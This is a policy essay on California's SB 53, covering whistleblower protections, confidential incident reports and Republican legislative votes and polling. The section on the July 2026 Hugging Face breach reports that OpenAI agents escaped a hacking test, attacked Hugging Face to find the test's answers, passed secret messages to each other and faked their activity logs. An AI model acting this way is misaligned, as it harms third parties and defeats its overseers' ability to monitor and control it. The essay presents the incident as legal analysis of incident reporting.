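Outsiders can check whether a developer's documents are consistent with one another, but usually only its employees can tell whether they match what the company did. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report dangers or violations. It also requires developers to send the state two kinds of confidential reports.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

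In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the transparency proposal with Dean Ball, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

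OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators.

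Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had meanwhile argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower rules mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the dangers that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

### Whom SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 gave frontier developers new legal duties, so the protection now covers any of their employees who reports a false safety claim or a failure to follow the company's safety framework. The act also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

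These *covered employees* are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the scope of this phrase is unclear. It might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few people on the safety team.

Suppose Ruth tests models for Alder, the imaginary large developer from earlier sections. Her results suggest that a new model could help a novice cause an epidemic, but Alder plans to release it anyway. In its framework, Alder promises only to apply safeguards "as appropriate", so the release might not violate anything.

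Ruth is almost certainly a covered employee. To be protected, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that Alder's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to be right, but a rumour from another team probably wouldn't be enough. The danger must also meet the act's threshold, which for casualties is more than 50 people. LawAI worries that this threshold will deter people from reporting, because an employee can rarely estimate the casualties from a new technology. New York protects workers who report a serious danger to even one person.

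Ruth can take her concern to a manager, another covered employee with power to investigate it, a federal authority or the state Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. Because Alder is a large frontier developer, it must also give her a way to report anonymously inside the company. She needs only a good-faith belief to use that channel. Alder must update her monthly on its investigation and response, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If Ruth accuses the chief executive, the act exempts Alder from sharing her report with him.

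Anonymity may not protect her much. If only four people saw the test results, Alder can guess who complained, and LawAI notes that the act doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out. The internal channel requires only a sincere belief, so a colleague who misreads a chart and reports a danger in good faith has used it properly. But if Alder identifies and fires him, he may have no claim under SB 53, because its ban on retaliation covers only employees who had reasonable cause for their belief.

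LawAI also criticises the external channels for having no confidentiality requirements, but this overstates the problem with the hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, existing law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

Suppose Alder fires Ruth two months after she calls the hotline and calls it a reorganisation. If she sues, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it needn't have been the only one. Alder must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. The section (text at FindLaw) also lets the court make Alder pay her reasonable legal fees if she wins. She can ask for a temporary order against the retaliation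 while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal by Alder wouldn't suspend the order.

These rules protect Ruth better than her colleagues and the outsiders who work with her.

| Person | Reports a violation of SB 53 | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who tests for dangerous abilities | Protected | Protected |
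| An Alder employee who works on billing | Protected by the general law | Not protected by SB 53 |
| A contractor Alder hires to attack its models in tests | Not protected | Not protected |
| An outside firm that evaluates Alder's models | Not protected | Not protected |

Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections late in drafting, which matters because developers often hire contractors for safety testing. A contractor could argue in court that years of full-time work for Alder made him an employee in practice, but that would be a considerable risk. It is also unclear whether the act protects former employees, since its definition doesn't mention them.

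The Attorney General may not be able to do much with Ruth's report. He can sue Alder for violating the law, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for him to intervene against a danger that involves no violation. He can also pass the report to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, his office has said it is hiring an AI expert, which should at least help it understand the report.

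The official fine for retaliation is also small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation under the Labor Code, and the $1 million penalty for other violations doesn't apply. Ruth's own lawsuit is a bigger threat to Alder.

### Insiders instead of inspectors

The free-market case for these rules is that employees can expose deception without the state keeping permanent inspectors. An inspector would need access to Alder's offices, months to learn how its tests work and a salary whether or not Alder did anything wrong. Ruth already knows the tests, and the state has to act only when she or someone like her reports a problem. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners can't gather individuals' knowledge of their own circumstances. He was writing about prices, but an official who wants to know whether a laboratory skipped a test faces the same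 difficulty.

Whistleblower rules also make the ban on false statements more credible, because a company deciding whether to exaggerate its safety record has to consider that anyone who has seen the real record might report the exaggeration.

Employees can have motives of their own, though. Some safety researchers think their employer should build its models more slowly or not at all, and a report gives them legal leverage in what may be a disagreement about strategy. A tester might also file a report a week before Alder planned to dismiss him for missing deadlines. Alder would then need good records to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. But California already applied this burden of proof to retaliation claims under its general whistleblower law, so SB 53 makes firing people only slightly harder.

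### The freedom-of-contract objection

SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A libertarian can reasonably object that two adults agreed to those terms. For example, a developer called Alder might offer Ruth $400,000 a year with strict secrecy or $350,000 without it, and she might prefer the higher salary. The act removes that choice for reports to the authorities. It may also encourage Alder to tell fewer employees about bad test results, which could make its models less safe.

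The best reply is that strangers who never agreed to the contract could die because of what it conceals. Even a minimal state needn't enforce a promise to hide a fraud from its victims, and courts have long refused to enforce agreements to conceal crimes. This argument supports protecting reports that Alder lied or broke its framework. It is weaker for Ruth's report of a lawful danger, because Alder has committed no fraud. Protecting her report has to be justified by harm to third parties, as in Friedman's example of the physician who starts an epidemic.

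The act also leaves most secrecy terms in force. Alder can still forbid Ruth to give its research to a rival or its test results to a newspaper, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. If OpenAI's 2024 agreement were signed today, the act would stop OpenAI from using it against a covered employee's report to the Attorney General, but wouldn't necessarily let someone like Kokotajlo criticise the company in public.

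OpenAI's case is awkward for both sides of this argument. The company dropped the terms without any new law, so a libertarian can say that public embarrassment was enough. But the embarrassment began only when an employee gave up his equity to avoid signing and documents reached a reporter. People who had signed couldn't lawfully have warned new recruits that the agreement existed. The agreement is also a poor example of free bargaining, because the company presented it to employees as they were leaving, with equity they had already earned at stake.

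### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on whistleblowing comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), which traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds that the companies hadn't revealed themselves, employees uncovered 17 percent, the media 13 percent, regulators outside the financial markets 13 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

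These figures support the case for insiders, since employees uncovered more frauds than any kind of professional watchdog. But employees uncovered only about one fraud in six, so insiders are not enough on their own.

Employees had good reasons to stay silent. Of the employee whistleblowers the economists could identify by name, 82 percent had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Money seemed to change employees' behaviour. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, usually between 15 and 30 percent. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

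Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways and the number of cases was small. The sample also leaves out undetected fraud. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that protection from being fired may not be enough to make many employees come forward.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Adding one would be easy to defend on free-market grounds, since it would pay for results and need no inspectors. But the False Claims Act works partly because its rewards are so large, and SB 53's fines are too small to fund much. A quarter of the $1 million maximum fine would be $250,000, less than a year's pay for many AI researchers and far less than some would lose in equity.

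Fraud in a company's accounts is also easier to prove than danger from an AI model. An accountant can show that a sale never happened, while Ruth can show only that her tests point to a risk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's results probably apply better to employees who report a lie about a test than to those who predict a disaster.

### Senator Grassley's bill

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. He had helped write the 1986 amendments that strengthened the False Claims Act's rewards. The original co-sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office said the bill was a response to AI companies' restrictive severance and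 nondisclosure agreements.

The bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger, and it covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Ruth's colleagues in the table above would all be better off under the bill.

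LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that workers could take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. The bill is therefore stricter about confidentiality agreements than SB 53, yet three Republican senators backed it.

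Grassley's and Hawley's support for the bill is only weak evidence that free-market critics accept such rules. Grassley has championed whistleblowers in government and business for decades, and Hawley is better known for attacking large technology companies than for defending economic liberty. But the bill avoids two of the usual objections because it requires no company to publish anything and creates no new agency.

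*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the committee responsible for the bill, to support it. The bill had made no visible progress by summer 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still showed it in committee in July, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, listed only one enacted AI law, on a different subject.

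### Reports that only the state sees

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers. The office may let companies comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, which should appeal to trade groups that dislike overlapping state laws.

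Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They matter because a company's most capable model is often unreleased, so no transparency report covers it. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public.

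Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to submit them through a confidential portal. Because customers can't read the reports, the argument that disclosure helps buyers choose a safer product doesn't apply to them. A defence of the reports has to rest on Ball and Kokotajlo's other argument, that better-informed legislators will write better laws.

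Companies benefit from keeping their reports to the state confidential, because rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers can't easily use them. But a libertarian may find a confidential report harder to accept than a public document, because the state gets information about private firms that the market doesn't.

It isn't clear how widely officials will share the information, even within government. SB 53 expressly allows them to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The state emergency agency that receives the summaries must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A summary describing a danger to national security could therefore remain within that agency.

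### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of how well the company's models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test, and the agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. If the event was a critical safety incident, a report was due by 5 August at the latest.

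| What counts as a critical safety incident | The breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No reported harm on anything like that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Control was lost, but with no reported injury |
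| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of the last category and concludes that it was unclear whether the law applied. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but when the paper was written in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. An agent can use every available means to finish a task without deceiving anyone.

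Later evidence makes deception easier to argue. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an independent investigation published in late August found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to deceive the people who monitor it.

The act's exclusion for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena have a better reading than some accounts, which treat the fact that the incident happened during a test as decisive. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

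They thought the hardest requirement to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and the known financial damage was limited. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct that the act names as possible causes of catastrophe. The state could plausibly argue that this conduct showed a greater risk even though the damage was small. A court could rule either way, and a cautious developer would have filed a report.

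The state took the opposite view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether any reports had arrived through the portal. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services gave no number. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters' transcript. He had said earlier that what the state knew came from voluntary public disclosure. In that exchange, Bauer-Kahan mentioned the thresholds for deaths and damage, but neither she nor Snow discussed deception.

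OpenAI therefore seems not to have filed a report under SB 53, although nobody has confirmed this, and outsiders cannot easily check because the reports are confidential. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act. Snow's answer also came before the finding about faked logs. In September, his office told Mission Local that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

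An OpenAI employee's right to report was broader than the company's duty to report. Before the agents attacked anyone, a covered employee who saw the warning signs could have gone to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was violating its framework or creating a catastrophic danger.

### Waiting for harm before requiring a report

Legislators narrowed the definition. The committee's list of changes meant to address opponents' concerns includes limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This also weakens the 24-hour rule, because a developer that learns its model is about to help someone release a pathogen has no critical safety incident to report until the harm begins, unless the model also deceived its developer.

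Free-market critics often ask for proof of harm before the state restricts a business. That is reasonable for a ban or a licence, but much less so for a duty to report, because near misses are some of the best evidence about whether a danger is real. Airlines report close calls to regulators for this reason. A critic who thinks catastrophic AI risk is mostly speculation should want those reports, since many uneventful years would support that view.

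SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the breach. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased.

Most public information about the breach comes from Hugging Face and from OpenAI, which chose to publish its own account and let investigators in. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, and Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. This voluntary disclosure is much better than nothing, and Bauer-Kahan suggested it was probably more useful than a report under SB 53 would have been. But a company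 that volunteers information attracts more criticism than one that stays quiet, which gives other companies a reason to disclose less.

OpenAI itself asked California in August to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Ziosi et al. (2026) also conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Ball, the critic of SB 1047, served on that report's advisory group.

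Legislators will get some information from the confidential reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. The emergency office's web page for the act showed no summaries in August 2026, before any were due.

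The summaries must be anonymous and combine information from different reports, which will be difficult with so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer and xAI as the only other publicly known frontier developer of any size. If the first summary describes a single incident in any detail, most readers could guess which company was involved, so the office may leave out the details that would make the summary useful.

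## How Republican legislators and voters responded in California

Republican legislators leave a clearer record than other free-market critics because the state publishes each legislator's vote. All ten Republicans in the California Senate voted for SB 53 in May 2025, but only four of the 20 in the Assembly did in September. Between those votes, Wiener added the publication requirements that make SB 53 a disclosure law, then weakened several of them.

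### The bill that passed the Senate 37–0

The version of SB 53 that the Senate considered in spring 2025 protected employees of frontier developers who reported dangers, and it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. It did not require any company to publish a safety framework or transparency report. An early Senate committee analysis, reproduced on CalMatters' page for the bill, lists twelve supporters and no opponents. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate's judiciary committee approved the bill 13–0 in April and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of bills that legislators expect to pass without debate.

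The full Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May. A later Senate floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) shows that every Republican senator voted for it and that the three senators who did not vote were Democrats. The bill did not yet require disclosure, so the vote does not show that Republicans approved of mandatory disclosure. The Assembly's analyses of the later version still printed the Senate vote at the top, which makes it easy to misread as support for the disclosure rules.

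The vote wasn't a libertarian endorsement either. The bill included CalCompute, a plan for a publicly owned cloud platform, to be drawn up by a group that included union representatives. The group could start work only if the Legislature funded it, so a yes vote committed no money, but a strict libertarian would still have voted no.

On 1 July, the Assembly's judiciary committee approved the bill 12–0. Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025) records three Republicans in favour: Diane Dixon, Alexandra Macedo and Kate Sanchez.

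A week later, Wiener rewrote his AI safety bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* connects the change to the final report of Newsom's expert group, published the month before. The new version would require large developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and, from 2030, hire outside auditors.

Republican support was thinner when the Assembly's privacy committee voted on this version on 16 July. According to Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025) for that hearing, Dixon voted yes, but Macedo, Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson didn't vote.

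### The concessions before the final votes

Wiener then made substantial concessions. LegiScan dates the main amendments to 2 and 5 September, after the Assembly's appropriations committee had passed the bill 11–1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the changes since its July hearing as a response to opponents' concerns.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
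| **Outside audits** | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| **Revenue threshold for a large developer** | $100 million | $500 million |
| **Models below the computing threshold** | Some covered | Excluded |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $10 million | $1 million |
| **Power to adjust which developers the bill covers** | Attorney General | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| **Contractors who report dangers** | Protected | Not protected |
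| **Risk assessments of models used internally** | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| **Local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risk** | Still allowed | Preempted |

The amendments also reworded the bill's central duty, which in July required a developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail" and by September required it to describe how it "approaches" each topic. They excluded falls in share prices from the definition of property damage and exempted risks created by the federal government's lawful activity.

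Nearly all of this should have appealed to free-market critics. Preempting local rules, for example, spared developers separate requirements from San Francisco and Los Angeles. Removing contractors weakened protection for people who expose fraud, so it is less clearly a free-market change, but it reduced what companies had to do.

The amendments were large enough that the bill had to go back to the privacy committee, as its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The same four Republicans could vote on the July and September versions, so comparing their votes helps show whether the changes won them over. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows that the concessions gained no Republican votes. Dixon voted yes both times, DeMaio and Patterson didn't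 vote either time, and Macedo moved from not voting to voting no.

The next day, the full Assembly passed the bill 59–7. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) lists the votes by name but not by party. The Republicans are identifiable because all 20 had voted together against a procedural motion earlier that day. Dixon, Sanchez, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson voted for SB 53. Macedo, DeMaio, David Tangipa, Stan Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Josh Hoover and Greg Wallis voted against it. The other nine Republicans didn't vote. No Democrat voted no, and five of the 60 didn't vote.

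The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) gives only the totals. If the eight opponents were all Republicans, which seems likely, at most two of the party's ten senators supported the final bill.

| Vote in 2025 | Version of the bill | Total | Republicans for | Against | Not voting | Share of Republicans for |
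|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate judiciary committee, 8 April | Whistleblowers and CalCompute | 13–0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Senate appropriations committee, 23 May | Same | 6–0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Full Senate, 28 May | Same | 37–0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Assembly judiciary committee, 1 July | Same | 12–0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Assembly privacy committee, 16 July | Disclosure duties added | 10–0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 25% |
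| Assembly privacy committee, 11 September | Disclosure duties weakened | 12–1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Full Assembly, 12 September | Same | 59–7 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20% |
| Full Senate, 13 September | Same | 29–8 | Probably 0 to 2 | Probably 8 | Probably 0 to 2 | Probably 20% or less |

The concessions may have won at most two Republican votes in the Assembly. Dixon had supported every version, and Sanchez had supported the bill before it contained any disclosure duties. Gonzalez and Johnson sat on neither the judiciary nor the privacy committee, so the concessions could have won them over, or they could have liked the July version just as much. Macedo went from yes to not voting to no as the bill got weaker.

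### What it means not to vote

The most common Republican response in the Assembly was to cast no vote, as nine members did. They were probably in the chamber, because all nine have recorded votes on a gambling bill that the Assembly took up just before SB 53. They could also have added their votes later, since an Assembly rule allows this if it doesn't change the outcome. Other members presumably used that rule, because the Senate's analysis gave the Assembly result as 45–7 and the Journal's final count is 59–7.

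A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly regardless of how many members vote, so not voting has the same effect on the outcome as voting no, but it lets a legislator avoid going on record. A Republican who thought SB 53 was a serious attack on economic liberty would presumably have wanted to go on record against it. The nine non-votes look more like indifference, or reluctance to upset either business groups or constituents who worry about AI.

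Four of the 11 Republicans who voted, or 36 percent, supported the bill. But 20 percent is the fairer figure because it also counts the members who didn't vote, who were deliberately withholding their support.

### The comparison with SB 1047

If weaker rules win over sceptics, SB 53 should have drawn more support than SB 1047. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024. In late August, the Assembly passed it 48–16 and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9.

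| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **First Senate vote** | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| **Assembly vote** | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| **Share of Assembly votes cast against** | 25% | 11% |
| **Final Senate vote** | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| **Share of final Senate votes cast against** | 23% | 22% |

In the Assembly, SB 53 drew fewer than half as many opposing votes as SB 1047, even though Republicans held three more seats than in August 2024. This is the best evidence from California that dropping the safety mandates reduced resistance. But the totals don't show how much of the drop came from Republicans, because Democrats could also vote against SB 1047. Dixon and Sanchez sat in the Assembly in both years, so their votes on the earlier bill would be a better test of whether SB 53 changed anyone's mind.

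The final Senate votes weaken the compromise argument because they were almost identical. About as many senators opposed the much weaker bill as had opposed SB 1047.

In both years, Senate opposition grew between May and the end of the session, from one vote to nine on SB 1047 and from none to eight on SB 53. Wiener had softened SB 1047 over the summer too. Part of the fall in Republican support for SB 53 may therefore have little to do with its content. Legislators pay closer attention to a bill once it is likely to become law, and lobbyists have had time to reach them by then.

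### Why Republican support fell

The timing suggests that some Republicans objected to disclosure itself. Republican support in Assembly committees fell from three of three to one of four in the two weeks when the bill gained its publication duties, and it didn't recover when Wiener removed the audits and cut the fine. But the two committees had different members. Only Dixon and Macedo sat on both, and of those two only Macedo stopped supporting the bill. The July rewrite added fines and auditors as well as the duty to publish, and Macedo could have objected to any of them.

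Another vote that weekend suggests that Republican senators did not dislike required disclosure in general. The Senate passed SB 11, an AI bill by the Democrat Angelique Ashby, 37–0. It would have required companies that offer tools for creating digital replicas of people to warn users that misuse could bring legal liability. The chamber had only 30 Democrats, so at least seven Republicans voted for it. However, a one-line notice about deepfakes is far less demanding than a published account of how a company manages catastrophic risk.

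SB 11 also makes it harder to attribute the result to a preference for federal rules. A senator who believed that states should stay out of AI altogether would have opposed both bills. A senator could still accept a state rule on deepfakes and want Congress to handle weapons and national security, which would be a fairly sensible division of labour. SB 53 made some allowance for this view by providing for equivalent federal reporting rules.

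Party loyalty explains the Senate vote on SB 53 better than the Assembly vote. That weekend the Senate passed bills on public campaign financing, changes of name and gender, and notices about workers' rights by the same 29–8 vote, which suggests that Republicans treated SB 53 as one more Democratic bill. LegiScan lists two Democratic sponsors for SB 53 and no Republican ones. Relations between the parties were also unusually bad because Democrats had just pushed through a plan to redraw California's congressional districts in their favour.

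In the Assembly, Republicans often did vote as a bloc that night, as four other contested bills show.

| Bill | Republicans for | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| SB 57, a report on data centres and electricity | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| SB 63, a Bay Area tax measure for public transport | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| SB 274, limits on licence-plate readers | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| SB 295, collusion through pricing algorithms | 0 | 19 | 1 |

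Many routine bills passed that night with no opposition, so these four bills show only that Republicans could vote together when they wanted to, which they did not do on SB 53. SB 295 is probably the closest comparison, because it also regulated businesses' use of software. Dixon, Johnson and Sanchez all voted against it a few hours after supporting SB 53, and all four of SB 53's Republican supporters opposed Wiener's own transport bill. SB 53 evidently appealed to them in a way that other regulation from the same Democrats did not.

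The timing of the votes is equally consistent with industry lobbying and with an objection to disclosure. The spring version of the bill had no registered opponents, but by 11 September five business groups opposed it and four more opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The groups started to object when the new duties appeared, so the votes can't show whether legislators were responding to the lobbying or to the duties themselves.

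But lobbying alone doesn't explain how Republicans voted. In their joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and the two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry" and argued that existing law already protected people who report unsafe or illegal conduct. Yet every Republican senator had voted for special whistleblower rules in May. The same groups lobbied Democrats, 55 of whom voted for the bill in the Assembly.

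Legislators may also have had too little time to notice the concessions. The last major amendments came out on 5 September, six days before the hearing, and the committee warned that some advocates might not yet have updated their positions. At the hearing, each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each. The Assembly voted the next night. A Republican who had decided in July that SB 53 was too burdensome could easily have based their vote on the old bill.

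Party loyalty is probably the best of these explanations for how Republicans voted in the Senate. In the Assembly, the evidence fits a party with no fixed view of the bill, where a few members liked it, a few more disliked it, and most had no reason to take a side. Roll calls don't record motives, so a speech in which Macedo or Hoover gave a reason would be better evidence than any of these inferences.

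### Why Republican votes are a poor measure of free-market opinion

Republican votes can diverge widely from libertarian opinion. SB 274, the licence-plate bill, would have limited how long public agencies could keep records of where people had driven. Libertarians who fear state surveillance have good reason to like that limit, but all 20 Assembly Republicans voted against the bill. Republicans also departed from libertarian opinion in the spring by voting for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing project.

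Legislators also have to accept or reject a bill as a whole. A legislator who supports SB 53's ban on false statements but opposes its incident reports and dislikes CalCompute, which stayed in the final act, still has only one vote. The roll calls therefore can't show which parts of the bill free-market critics find acceptable.

Republican votes didn't affect the outcome, because Democrats held 60 of the 80 Assembly seats and could pass the bill alone. A minority legislator can then vote no to please business groups, or yes to please worried parents, without being responsible for the result. In a closely divided legislature, sponsors would have had to bargain for Republican votes, and those votes would have been better evidence of what Republicans were willing to accept.

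### What Republican voters say about AI rules

In national polls, Republican voters support AI rules much more than California's Republican legislators supported SB 53. In February 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed about 3,600 registered voters on rules for AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Respondents saw arguments for and against each proposal before answering. Sixty-seven percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats supported requiring companies to disclose to the government, on request, how they had trained such a system.

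But Republicans in that survey liked the heavier rules slightly more than disclosure. Some 76 percent supported a compulsory test before anyone could use the system, and 74 percent supported government audits. If ordinary Republicans thought like libertarians, disclosure should have been the most popular of the three proposals. Many voters probably find it more natural to have the government check a dangerous product than to read about it themselves.

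The proposals differ from SB 53 in important ways. They would have required disclosure to the government rather than the public, and they covered systems that decide on loans or jobs, whose harms are easier to picture than a catastrophe. The survey still gives reason to doubt that voters rank AI rules in the order a free-market think tank would.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, more than 3,000 American adults chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Seventy-nine percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats chose the rules. Respondents weren't told what the rules would be or who would pay for them, so people with very different laws in mind could give the same answer.

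Californians' answers to poll questions about SB 1047 show how much the wording can matter. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled them three times in the summer of 2024. It described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. In the three polls, 59, 65 and 70 percent supported the bill.

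In its poll question, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, and warned of fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups and of jobs leaving the state. Among respondents, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

Both polls' descriptions of SB 1047 were selective, but the Chamber's was worse, because the bill's cost threshold exempted nearly all small start-ups. The gap between the polls suggests that most people had no settled opinion of the bill and were reacting to the description in the question. A legislator would have been unwise to rely on either result.

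The two polls can't show whether the language of consumer protection wins over conservatives, because each sponsor changed the facts in the question as well as the tone. David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber isolated the effect of wording in an experiment on climate policy, *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010). They offered people a choice between products such as airline tickets, one of which included a surcharge to pay for reducing carbon emissions. They called the surcharge a "carbon offset" for some participants and a "carbon tax" for others. The label made little difference to Democrats, but Republicans were much less willing to choose the product when the surcharge was called a tax.

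Their result makes it plausible that some conservatives who reject "AI safety regulation" would accept the same duties if they were called fraud prevention. But Republican politicians have campaigned against the word "tax" for decades, and "AI safety" had no comparable history in 2025, so the effect could be much smaller. To measure it for SB 53, researchers would have to give conservatives identical facts about the bill and vary only the label. They would also need to identify libertarians separately, because a Republican who dislikes technology companies might welcome a rule that a libertarian rejects.

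## Which free-market organizations and companies endorsed SB 53

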